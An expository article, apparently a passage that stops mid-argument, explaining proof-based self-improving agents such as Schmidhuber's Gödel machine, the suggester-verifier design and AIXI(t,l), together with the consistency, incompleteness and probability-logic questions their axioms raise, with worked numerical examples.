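# Axioms for agents that prove theorems about probability and utility, and the assumption that those axioms are consistent

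## What does it mean for an agent to act on proofs?

A proof-based agent is a program that takes an action only after it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goals better than some default. The best-known design is the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems limit what such a program can prove. The design uses mathematical logic to define a proof and decision theory to define what makes one action better than another.

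### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system consists of a language, which determines which strings of symbols count as sentences; axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof; and rules of inference, which allow new sentences to be derived from earlier ones. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the requirement that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A program can therefore check any proposed proof line by line.

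A fragment of arithmetic will do as an example. Its language has the symbol 0, a symbol s for "the next number after", the plus sign and the equals sign, so that s(0) is the number one and s(s(0)) is the number two. It has two axioms:

- x + 0 = x
- x + s(y) = s(x + y)

It also has two rules. One may put any number expression in place of a variable, and one may replace an expression by another that the system has already shown to be equal to it. Here is a proof that one plus one is two:

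1. s(0) + 0 = s(0), from the axiom x + 0 = x, with s(0) in place of x.
2. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), from the axiom x + s(y) = s(x + y), with s(0) in place of x and 0 in place of y.
3. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)), from line 2, after replacing s(0) + 0 by s(0) as line 1 allows.

A checker needs no idea of what "plus" means. It compares strings of symbols, and that is all it does.

The systems that logicians use differ from this one mainly in size. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, adds multiplication, the ordinary rules of logic and the principle of induction (if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it). ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough to derive all ordinary mathematics. Schmidhuber uses A to denote the formal system inside the agent.

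### Expected utility

The theorems relevant to an agent compare actions with uncertain results. Suppose an agent owns 100 coins and is offered a gamble that would leave it with 400 coins with probability 0.4 and none with probability 0.6. The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, as LibreTexts' *Probability and Decision Making Value and Utility* explains. Accepting the gamble has an expected value of 0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 0 = 160 coins, compared with 100 for refusing.

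But coins may be a poor measure of what the agent cares about. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. Say that having no coins has utility 0, having 100 has utility 10, and having 400 has utility 20, so that the first hundred coins matter as much as the next three hundred. The expected utility of accepting is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8, and the expected utility of refusing is 10, so an agent that maximises expected utility refuses.

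The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses two types of argument for the rule of maximising this quantity. Some are theorems that derive the rule from conditions on an agent's preferences, and others are statistical arguments about the long run. It also covers alleged counterexamples. Designs for proof-based agents mostly take the rule as given. Schmidhuber uses the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life, and he notes that a designer could choose another formalizable goal, such as making the worst case as good as possible.

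If A contains axioms that state the two probabilities and the three utilities, then "refusing has higher expected utility than accepting" comes down to 10 > 8, and the agent can prove it from A by arithmetic, much as in the example above. A sentence like this is the agent's target theorem, which it must prove before it acts. The outcome of the gamble is still uncertain, and refusing may turn out worse than accepting would have, but the theorem is about the average, which the axioms settle. The first entry in Schmidhuber's list of frequently asked questions is whether formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world at all. He replies that it does, given axioms for probability and expected reward, and points out that machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about methods for handling chance.

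### Consistent, sound, complete

How much an agent can trust its theorems depends on the properties of A. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if all its theorems are true. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation.

Soundness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation are never both true. But a consistent system can be unsound. Suppose the designer mistakenly writes 0.6 into the axioms as the probability of winning the gamble, when the real probability is 0.4. A then proves that accepting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is more than 10, so the agent takes a gamble it should have refused. A is still consistent, because its axioms are all true of a possible gamble in which the probability of winning is 0.6.

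Inconsistency does damage of a different order. Suppose A proves some sentence P and also proves not-P, and let Q be any sentence whatever. Then A proves Q in three lines:

1. P, which is already a theorem.
2. P or Q, from line 1, since an "or" sentence follows from either of its parts.
3. Q, from line 2 together with the theorem not-P, which rules out the first part.

Logicians call this explosion. For an agent, Q might be "giving away every coin has higher expected utility than keeping them". An inconsistent A proves that sentence and the opposite one too, so that every action the agent could consider has its target theorem, and what the agent does depends on which proof it happens to find first. (An inconsistent system is also complete, in a useless way, since it proves everything.)

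Most systems are incomplete, often for simple reasons. The two axioms for addition above prove 0 + s(0) = s(0), and the corresponding equation for every other particular number, but even with the ordinary rules of logic added, they neither prove nor refute the general law 0 + x = x. Adding induction makes the law provable. Gödel discovered a kind of incompleteness that no such addition can repair.

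### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language has sentences the system neither proves nor refutes. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency; the logician J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.) One can add an undecided sentence as an axiom, but if the enlarged system is consistent and a program can still check its proofs, it has undecided sentences of its own.

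Seven axioms about 0, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough arithmetic for incompleteness. Some systems that don't contain this much arithmetic are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel lists the theory of whole numbers with addition alone, the elementary theory of the real numbers, and Euclidean geometry. A Gödel machine is not one of these systems, because its A includes the standard axioms of arithmetic along with much else.

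Stating the second incompleteness theorem requires a sentence in the language of A that expresses A's own consistency. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, which turns facts about proofs into facts about numbers. "A is consistent" then becomes the claim that no number is the code of a proof in A of 0 = 1. The theorem states that if A is consistent and contains enough arithmetic (a little more than before), A does not prove this sentence. An agent that found a proof of it in A would therefore learn that A is inconsistent. Such a proof exists when A is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

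Both theorems concern what one particular system proves. Neither shows that a truth is unprovable in every system, and the second does not show that A's consistency is unknowable or even doubtful. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* explains that a system need not be stronger than another to prove the other consistent. For example, adding "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom to a modest system of arithmetic produces a system that is neither stronger nor weaker than ZFC. The new system trivially proves that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC itself cannot prove if it is consistent. Such a proof gives little reassurance to anyone who doubted the axiom.

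### Consistent systems with false theorems

The second theorem lets us build a consistent system that proves a false statement of pure mathematics. The logician Robert Solovay gave the standard example in *PA is consistent* (2004), a mailing list post, where he added the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the added axiom is false, but the new system is still consistent. A contradiction in the new system would mean that Peano arithmetic alone could refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

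A system can hold a false claim about numbers without ever contradicting itself. According to the axiom, some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. For any particular number, the system can check that it codes no such proof, but it can't rule out all numbers at once, so it never refutes the axiom. An agent with these axioms would be certain that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually halt, and it could wait forever for it to do so.

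Solovay's questioner had doubts about Peano arithmetic itself, so he might have found the example unconvincing. Solovay therefore observed that the same construction works with the seven-axiom system in place of Peano arithmetic, and that the argument then needs only the most cautious methods that logicians recognise.

The phenomenon is not limited to sentences about consistency. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* points out that logic alone does not rule out the possibility that the conjecture is true and ZFC is consistent, but ZFC proves that there is a counterexample. Few mathematicians worry about this, because they believe that the axioms of ZFC are true, which is a stronger belief than that they are consistent.

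A blog post from Oxford University Press (2016) extends this point. Call Solovay's odd system T. T is consistent, so the sentence "T is consistent" is true, but adding it to T produces a contradiction. This is because T proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and, since T contains Peano arithmetic, also proves that T is inconsistent. Adding the false sentence "T is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. Checking for contradictions is therefore an unreliable way to tell true axioms from false ones.

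### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two parts, which Sotala, Fabiano and Alex_Altair call the solver and the searcher in *Gödel Machine*. The solver deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The searcher runs alongside it and generates pairs of a candidate program and a proof in A. It looks for a pair whose proof ends in a target theorem, which states that running the candidate program now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search. The machine rewrites itself only when the searcher finds such a pair. It then runs the candidate program, which may replace the solver, the searcher or both.

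The rewrites can be small. In an example from Schmidhuber, a machine controls an agent whose goal is to avoid hunger. It is 8:00 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine doesn't have time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but a proof that leaving now is better than staying should be short. The machine can change that small part of its plans and work out the details on the way.

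The machine cannot make an improvement that A cannot prove to be one, however large the improvement is. Schmidhuber accepts this as a consequence of Gödel's first theorem and thinks it should not worry anyone, since humans could not do much without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness either. This argument is a little hasty, because the first theorem limits what A proves, and a human designer who sees that A lacks some plausible axiom can still reason with that axiom.

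Everything therefore depends on A, which must describe the machine's hardware, initial code, environment and goal, as well as the mathematics of chance. Schmidhuber says little about the mathematics of chance. He writes that the theory of uncertainty "must be sufficiently rich", and that "this is no fundamental problem", because a designer can simply insert all the traditional axioms of probability theory. His main theorem, about the optimality of the rewrites, is stated "assuming consistency of the underlying formal system", and he says little about that condition either. It requires only consistency, and the system with the wrong probability of winning is also consistent. If A is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem prevents the machine from proving this in A.

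## Which axioms does such an agent need?

A Gödel machine needs axioms that let it work out what will happen if it rewrites itself and if it doesn't, and which is better. Schmidhuber sorts them into six groups: hardware, reward, environment, uncertainty, initial state and utility. All of them concern a computer whose whole memory is a single string of bits, the state s. The computer runs in steps from 1 to T, and s(t) is the state at step t. Parts of s hold the program p, inputs from the environment, outputs to it, the clock and the proof under construction.

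### The six groups

Hardware axioms describe how the state changes from one step to the next as the computer executes instructions. Schmidhuber's example concerns the instruction pointer, the part of a processor that holds the address of the next instruction. The pointer occupies bits 1 to 64 of the state, and a 0 in bit 65 means that no jump to another address is due. The axiom says that if the pointer holds the number n at step t, n is less than the largest number that fits in those bits, and bit 65 is 0, then the pointer holds n + 1 at step t + 1. A full set has sentences like this for everything the processor can do. Without them, the machine could not prove anything about what happens when a candidate program runs, even though it could read the program's code.

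Reward axioms give the value of events. For example, if only inputs from outside can change bits 17 and 18, an axiom might state that the total reward goes up by 3 whenever both bits are 1. Other axioms can subtract reward when a robot receives the input caused by bumping into an obstacle, or for each instruction the computer executes. Without reward axioms, a machine could predict its inputs but couldn't tell the good ones from the bad ones or show that a long search for proofs reduces its reward.

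Environment axioms restrict how the machine's inputs can depend on its outputs. They describe a set M of probability distributions and state that the true distribution, μ, is one of them. Schmidhuber lists several such axioms, some much stronger than others. M might contain every distribution that a program can compute. The axioms might instead state that the environment is a deterministic program drawn from the Speed Prior, a distribution that gives low probability to environments that take long to compute. A stronger axiom is that if the machine receives the same input at two steps, the environment is in the same state at both.

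Without environment axioms, the machine can prove almost nothing about its future inputs. Very weak axioms are not much better, because a theorem about all of M has to hold for every distribution in M. If M contains every computable distribution, a given rewrite helps the machine in some environments and ruins it in others, so the machine needs an axiom that specifies how much weight to give each environment. Some tasks avoid this problem, as in one of Schmidhuber's examples, where the machine receives a network of points and has until step T to find a short loop through all of them. Its only reward is 1 divided by the length of the best loop it finds, and it receives no further inputs, so there is almost nothing for environment axioms to describe.

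Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such axioms make logical certainty "an illusion". A proof about the environment depends on prior probabilities that the designer has assumed, and on the assumption that the machine's memory is reliable, so he concludes that these proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. I think that conclusion is too broad, because a proof excludes mistakes in reasoning from the assumptions to the decision, which a rough calculation may not. But he is right that a proof gives no further support to its assumptions.

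Uncertainty axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and statistics, and axioms about strings of bits. A typical one is that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms let the machine derive predictions from the other groups of axioms. Schmidhuber's sample theorem is that, for every μ in M, if certain bits of the state and the input have certain values now, then at some step among the next 15,596 a particular part of the input will read 011011 with a probability above 0.998. Without the uncertainty axioms, the machine could have the probability and reward of every outcome and still be unable to prove the average reward.

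Initial state axioms describe the memory at step 1, including the whole initial program, with statements such as "bits 7 to 9 at step 1 are 010". Together with the hardware axioms, they let the machine deduce later states that don't depend on inputs. For inputs, the machine has a command that turns what it observes into theorems. Without the initial state axioms, the remaining axioms would describe how the computer works but not which program is running on it, so the machine couldn't work out the value of leaving that program unchanged.

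Utility axioms define what the machine maximises. Schmidhuber's standard choice, the expected sum of future rewards, is in symbols

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is the expected value under μ, given s and Env. The reward axioms put a price on single events, and the utility axioms state what to do with the prices. Without them, the machine could predict the rewards of two futures in full detail and have no way to rank them.

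Schmidhuber doesn't write out A in full. He leaves out whatever a textbook on proof theory would contain, and considers it clear that a designer can axiomatise any abstract hardware model and any formal reward scheme. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), his later journal version, has the same groups and sample formulas. He leaves open the practical question of which useful theorems a designer should add as extra axioms so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

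### How the program can describe itself

The initial state axioms can describe the whole initial program even though they are part of it, because a program can contain instructions for producing a copy of itself. Schmidhuber points out that software may include a program that prints the software. A complete copy could not be stored inside the program, because it would have to be as long as the whole program and contain a copy of itself, and so on without end.

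The trick also works in English:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the whole line again. The words outside the quotation marks are the instruction, and the same words inside them are the material. Programs that print their own code, called quines, use the same two parts.

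*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) bases its account of self-improving programs on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a general version of this trick. For any computation that takes a program's code as input, the theorem provides a program that performs the computation on its own code. The paper also compares the theorem with John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself, which consists of a constructor and a tape that describes the constructor.

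A Gödel machine can therefore generate its initial state axioms as it needs them. To obtain the axiom about bits 7 to 9, it reconstructs its initial code, reads those three bits and records their values as the axiom. The axiom stays true no matter how often the machine rewrites itself, because it describes only step 1.

### The target theorem

One bit of the state, the switchbit, controls whether the machine rewrites itself. It starts at 0. If it is 1 at a chosen step t1, the machine hands control to the current candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog. The target theorem is

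u[s(t1) with switchbit = 1, Env(t1)] > u[s(t1) with switchbit = 0, Env(t1)]

The two sides describe situations that differ in only one bit. Only one of these situations will occur, but both have a value because u is defined for every state, including those that never arise. The theorem refers to a future step t1 because checking the proof and making the switch take time, so a comparison for the moment the proof ends would already be out of date.

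The right-hand side includes the rewards the machine would expect to earn if it switched later, not just those from keeping p forever. When the switchbit is 0, p continues to run, and p includes the searcher, which may later find a better candidate and a proof to go with it. The machine would then switch. To prove the target theorem, the machine must therefore show that switching to the present candidate now is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would find later, as well as better than never switching. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem depends on this point.

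The left-hand side likewise covers everything the candidate would later do, including its own rewrites. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that the machine checks only its first rewrite and that later ones could be destructive. He gives a similar answer to the worry that the machine might install a bogus utility function that assigns enormous rewards. Both sides of the theorem use the present u, so the values assigned by a new function don't affect the comparison.

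A relaxed version of the target theorem replaces > with ≥. A machine that uses it makes any rewrite it can prove will not make things worse, even if it brings no benefit. Schmidhuber uses this form in his example of an evening trip to the supermarket.

### How the machine builds a proof

The searcher runs many short programs, called proof techniques, which build proofs by issuing commands. A technique can:

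- append the n-th axiom to the proof;
- apply a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and append the result;
- delete a theorem to free memory, after which the proof can no longer use it;
- choose a piece of code as the candidate program;
- check whether the last theorem is a target theorem;
- turn the current contents of a part of memory into a theorem.

A technique has no command for adding a theorem of its own to the proof, and the machine stops it if it tries to apply a rule that doesn't fit. Every line of the proof is therefore an axiom, an observation or a consequence of earlier lines, so the machine doesn't need to verify the finished proof separately. This process doesn't check whether the axioms are true.

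The check command tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem and, if it is, whether enough time remains before t1. If both tests pass, the command sets the switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t1 and then starts the candidate program. Nothing else in the initial program can set the switchbit or start a candidate.

The searcher gives each technique w a probability P(w), with higher values for shorter techniques. It works in phases. In phase i, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 1/2^i for at most 2^i × P(w) steps. In phase 10, for example, a technique with probability 1/16 runs for at most 64 steps, and one with probability 1/1024 runs for at most one.

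A full implementation was still in progress in 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interviewed one of the people building it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. According to Zhang and colleagues, more recent self-improving systems have given up proofs of this kind and rely instead on statistical estimates or on tests against external benchmarks.

### A worked example

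Suppose 80 steps remain at t1 and p earns an average reward of 0.5 a step. Installing any new program takes 10 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. No program can earn more than 0.7 a step on average, and the searcher has found a candidate that earns exactly 0.7. If we count arithmetic among the uncertainty axioms, the proof of the target theorem could run as follows.

| Line | Statement | Axiom groups |
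|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 steps remain at t1. | Utility (the sum of rewards ends at step T) |
| 2 | p earns 0.5 a step on average. | Initial state (the code of p), hardware (what the code does), environment (which inputs follow), reward (what they are worth), uncertainty (the average) |
| 3 | Installing a program takes 10 steps without reward. | Hardware, reward |
| 4 | The candidate earns 0.7 a step on average. | Hardware, environment, reward, uncertainty |
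| 5 | No program earns more than 0.7 a step on average. | Environment, reward |
| 6 | Switching at t1 gives (80 − 10) × 0.7 = 49. | Utility, uncertainty |
| 7 | p never changes except by switching to a candidate. | Initial state, hardware |
| 8 | Never switching gives 80 × 0.5 = 40. | Utility, uncertainty |
| 9 | Waiting k steps and then switching gives at most 0.5k + (70 − k) × 0.7 = 49 − 0.2k. | Utility, uncertainty |
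| 10 | Leaving the switchbit at 0 gives at most 48.8. | Uncertainty (an average cannot exceed the largest value in it) |
| 11 | 49 > 48.8, so switching at t1 has higher utility. | Uncertainty |

Line 4 doesn't use the initial state axioms, because the candidate's code is in memory, where the machine can read it. Line 10 follows because the wait is at least one step long. Each step of waiting reduces the gain from switching by 0.2, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5, so after 45 steps switching is no better than keeping p. If the machine waits more than 70 steps, it has too little time left to finish the installation and ends up with less than 40. Switching twice doesn't help, since the second installation takes another 10 steps.

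The machine completes this proof without predicting which programs the searcher would find later, or when. Schmidhuber notes that a proof needs to show only which utility is higher, and that the exact values may remain unknown. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time the change takes, whatever the machine's total reward turns out to be.

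Line 5 makes the proof so short. Suppose the axioms allowed for a program that earns 1 per step. Finding it after k steps would give 0.5k + (70 − k) = 70 − 0.5k, which is more than 49 whenever k is below 42. The machine would then need another argument, such as a proof that its searcher won't find such a program in the next 42 steps. It may be very hard for a machine to prove such things about its own searcher.

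A candidate can also fail even though it is a clear improvement. One that earns 0.65 a step gives 70 × 0.65 = 45.5, well above the 40 from never switching. But a program that earns 0.7 a step would give more than 45.5 if the machine found it within the next 17 steps, so the machine can't accept the weaker candidate until it has dealt with that possibility.

### The suggester-verifier agent

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that needs much less from its axioms. It makes one observation o and takes one action a. An action includes both what the agent does in the world and which program it will run afterwards, so it treats rewriting itself like any other action.

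The agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation. It also has a suggester, a program that may be very capable but that the designer doesn't fully trust. The suggester returns either an error or an action together with a proof of the target theorem

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the fallback action. "Do nothing" can serve as the fallback, since it is at least unlikely to cause a disaster. As long as the theorems of the formal system are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy would have done.

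The formal system can be ordinary ZFC. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory and never has to calculate it. This definition contains the information about hardware, environment and rewards that the Gödel machine has in its axioms. Fallenstein and Soares remark that EU contains essentially all of the agent's model of the environment.

Two hardware axioms can contradict each other, for example if one states that an instruction sets bit 65 to 0 and another states that it sets the bit to 1. Such a contradiction would let the agent prove every statement. A proper definition can't introduce a contradiction, because it only names something that ZFC already proves to exist. If the designer describes the hardware wrongly in a definition, EU has the wrong values, but the mistake doesn't affect whether ZFC is consistent.

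If the fallback in the 80-step example is to run p for all the remaining steps, it gives 40. The candidate that earns 0.65 a step gives 45.5, so the suggester can prove the target theorem at once. It needs no upper limit on what other programs could earn and no theorem about future searches. But the agent may settle for 45.5 when waiting one more step would have given it 48.8.

The suggester can avoid reasoning about later rewrites only if the fallback is simple. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if the fallback is to carry on as a suggester-verifier agent, the design becomes essentially a Gödel machine. The right-hand side of the target theorem then includes later rewrites again, so the suggester has to reason about them.

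### AIXI(t,l)

AIXI(t,l), a design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses proofs to exclude programs that overestimate their own expected reward. It is a computable substitute for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward across all environments that a program could generate. AIXI gives an environment whose program is n bits long the weight 1/2^n, so simple environments count most. No program can calculate the resulting expected values exactly. AIXI(t,l) considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. A cycle is one action and the input that follows.

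In every cycle k, each program p proposes an action and also gives a number w_k, its estimate of its own future reward. The agent follows the program with the highest estimate, which would be a poor method if programs could output any number they liked. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore demands that no program claim to be better than it is. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, expresses the demand as a formula, VA(p), for "valid approximation":

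for every cycle k and every possible history up to k, w_k ≤ V_k

Here V_k is the expected future reward of p under AIXI's weighting of environments. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Before it acts at all, it generates every string of a fixed length L and keeps those that are proofs of VA(p) for some program p.
2. It discards the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs, and if one takes more than t steps, it sets that program's estimate to 0.
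4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate, receives the next input and begins the next cycle.

Some programs pass the test. A program can keep improving a lower bound on the best achievable reward, stop after a set number of steps and report the latest bound. A program that can't guarantee its estimate can report 0, which is always valid because rewards in this setting are never negative.

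VA(p) is a purely mathematical statement about a program and a weighted average. The formal system therefore needs arithmetic and a description of how programs run, but no axioms about the agent's hardware, initial state or particular environment. The weighting of environments replaces environment axioms, so Hibbard's complaint about assumed prior probabilities applies to the weighting too.

The formula allows underestimates, which can mislead the agent. Suppose one program would earn 49 but estimates 45, while another would earn 46 and estimates 46. The agent follows the second. Hutter proves that the agent's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof of VA(p). Valid estimates never exceed the true value, so a high one guarantees a high true value. But the agent can pass over a program that acts well if the program can't justify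 a high estimate, and it never considers a program for which VA(p) is true but has no short enough proof.

The agent needs an enormous amount of computation. The search for proofs takes time proportional to L² × 2^L, and each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l × t. A proof of 100 bits is only about as long as a dozen characters of ordinary text, yet there are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits.

AIXI(t,l) ignores the time its initial search takes when it compares programs, but a Gödel machine can take that time into account. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that starts with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. With suitable axioms, the machine can find a short proof that it should stop the initial search and start pressing the lever. The proof must establish what the machine is currently computing and how long this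 will take, so it needs hardware and initial state axioms, which AIXI(t,l) does not use.

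## How are probability and expected utility written in a formal system?

The 80-step proof assumed facts such as "an average cannot exceed the largest value in it", but a Gödel machine has to derive them from its uncertainty axioms. The standard axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, fill only a few lines. What an agent can prove with them depends on the formal language in which they are stated. In a small language, a program can settle every question about expected utility, but no program can do so in a language rich enough for an agent with an unlimited lifetime.

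### Kolmogorov's axioms

The axioms concern a set Ω of possible outcomes, a collection of events, and a function P that gives each event its probability. An event is a set of outcomes, such as all those in which the agent wins its gamble. The collection includes Ω itself, "not E" for each of its events E, and "E1 or E2 or …" for each finite or infinite sequence of its events. The axioms are:

1. P(E) ≥ 0 for every event E.
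2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. If no two of the events E1, E2, … can happen together, then P(E1 or E2 or …) = P(E1) + P(E2) + …

Because axiom 3 covers infinite sequences of events, it rules out a random choice among all the whole numbers in which each number has probability 0. The zeros would add up to 0, but axiom 2 requires a total of 1. If axiom 3 covered only finitely many events at a time, it would allow such a choice.

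A random variable X assigns a number to every outcome. For each number c, the outcomes with X ≤ c must form an event, so that the probability of X ≤ c is defined. The total reward of a Gödel machine is a random variable, since each possible history of the machine and its environment yields one total.

If X has finitely many possible values, its expectation E[X] is the sum of x × P(X = x) over those values. If X is non-negative and has infinitely many values, E[X] is the least upper bound of the expectations of all random variables that have finitely many non-negative values and never exceed X, as Shum explains in *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026). If X can also be negative, E[X] is the expectation of its positive part minus the expectation of its negative part, provided that these are not both infinite.

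The conditional expectation of X given an event B with positive probability is

E[X | B] = E[X × 1_B] / P(B)

where 1_B is 1 if B happens and 0 otherwise. For a fair die, let X be the number rolled and B the event that it is even. Then E[X × 1_B] = (2 + 4 + 6)/6 = 2 and P(B) = 1/2, so E[X | B] = 4. The Gödel machine's utility u(s, Env) is a conditional expectation in which X is the sum of the remaining rewards and B is the event that the machine and its environment are in the states s and Env. When there are so many possible states that each has probability 0, this formula would divide by 0. The general definition therefore makes the conditional expectation a random variable that depends only on the state and has the same average as X over every event about the state.

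One can also define probability from expectation. Halpern and Pucella give a short proof of this for random variables with finitely many values in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*. Suppose a function E satisfies E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y] and E[aX + b] = aE[X] + b, and E[X] ≤ E[Y] whenever X ≤ Y in every outcome. Then P(B) = E[1_B] satisfies the axioms for finitely many events, and E is the expectation under P. This approach suits an agent because the theorem it aims to prove is a comparison of expectations.

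### Linear inequalities about finitely many events

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, axiomatised a small language for statements about probability. Its basic sentences are inequalities involving weighted sums of probabilities, with whole numbers as weights. For example, 5P(w) ≤ 2 means that the probability of w is at most 0.4. One can combine these sentences with "and", "or" and "not", but the language cannot express "for every".

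Halpern and Pucella replace the probabilities by expectations, which they write as e. They treat a proposition as a random variable that is 1 where the proposition is true and 0 where it is false. If w is "the agent wins", then 20w + 2(not-w) is worth 20 if the agent wins and 2 if it loses. Their axioms for e are:

- Sum: e(X + Y) = e(X) + e(Y)
- Scale: e(aφ) = a × e(φ), for a number a and a proposition φ
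- False: e(false) = 0
- True: e(true) = 1
- Order: e(X) ≤ e(Y), if X ≤ Y in every possible world

The system also contains ordinary propositional logic and all valid statements about linear inequalities.

Take the gamble from the first section, but let the loser keep a few coins, so that losing has utility 2 instead of 0. Winning still has utility 20 and refusing has utility 10. The agent knows only that its probability of winning is at most 0.4. It can prove that refusing is better as follows:

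1. 5e(w) ≤ 2, an environment axiom.
2. e(20w + 2(not-w)) = e(20w) + e(2(not-w)), by Sum.
3. e(20w + 2(not-w)) = 20e(w) + 2e(not-w), from line 2 by Scale.
4. e(w + not-w) = e(true), by Order in both directions, since w + not-w and true are both 1 in every world.
5. e(w) + e(not-w) = 1, from line 4 by Sum and True.
6. e(20w + 2(not-w)) = 18e(w) + 2, from lines 3 and 5.
7. e(20w + 2(not-w)) ≤ 9.2, from lines 1 and 6.
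8. e(10 true) = 10, by Scale and True.
9. e(10 true) > e(20w + 2(not-w)), from lines 7 and 8.

The agent never learns its exact probability of winning. The theorem holds for every distribution that satisfies line 1. The system therefore covers Schmidhuber's "for every μ in M" without a quantifier, as long as linear inequalities describe M.

These axioms are complete in a different sense from the one in the first section. They prove every valid sentence, that is, every sentence true in all probability spaces. They neither prove nor refute e(w) ≥ 1/2, and they shouldn't, because it is true in some spaces and false in others.

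A program can also decide whether a sentence is valid by looking for probabilities that make it false. In the example, line 9 is false if 20x + 2(1 − x) ≥ 10, where x is the probability of winning. This requires x to be at least 0.444, but line 1 requires it to be at most 0.4, so no probabilities fit and line 9 follows from line 1. With more propositions, the program has one unknown for each combination of truth values. Deciding whether some probabilities fit is NP-complete, like deciding satisfiability in propositional logic. This means a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

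The language can't multiply two probabilities. It therefore can't state that two events are independent, which means that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Nor can it directly compare conditional expectations given different events, because E[X | A] > E[Y | B] becomes

E[X × 1_A] × P(B) > E[Y × 1_B] × P(A)

The Gödel machine's target theorem has this form if one distribution covers both values of the switchbit. A designer can avoid the products by giving separate axioms for the distributions after switching and after not switching. Alternatively, the language can include products, and according to *Sharpening complexity results in quantified probability logic*, a program can still decide the resulting sentences using memory polynomial in their length.

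Halpern and Pucella also give complete axioms for reasoning about the lowest expectation that any distribution in a set allows. The axiom Sum weakens to e(X + Y) ≥ e(X) + e(Y), because the distribution that is worst for X may not be worst for Y. This logic would suit a machine with the worst-case goal that Schmidhuber permits. Such a machine may rewrite itself where one with the usual target theorem can't. Suppose an event g has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, a rewrite is worth 4 for certain, and the present program is worth 10 if g happens and 0 otherwise. The lowest expectations are 4 for the rewrite and 2 for the present program, so the worst-case machine rewrites itself. But the present program has an expectation of 8 if g has probability 0.8, so no proof can show that the rewrite is better for every distribution in the set.

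### Adding quantifiers

Agents need sentences about every step, every program or every object of some kind. First-order logic can express these because it has "for every" and "there is". No program can decide which first-order sentences are valid, as one can for the small language. But a program can still list the valid sentences one by one, because Gödel proved in his doctoral thesis that each of them has a proof.

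Adding probability to first-order logic removes this advantage too. *Monodic Fragments of Probabilistic First-order Logic* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) cites Martín Abadi and Joseph Halpern's classic proof that no program can list the valid sentences of a first-order logic with probabilities over possible worlds. This kind of logic is used for an agent's beliefs, and even small fragments of it are undecidable.

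A short argument shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a random draw from a collection of objects. Suppose we have axioms stating that:

- every object has a positive probability of being the one drawn;
- every object has a successor with half its probability;
- every object except one, called 0, is the successor of exactly one object, and 0 is the successor of none.

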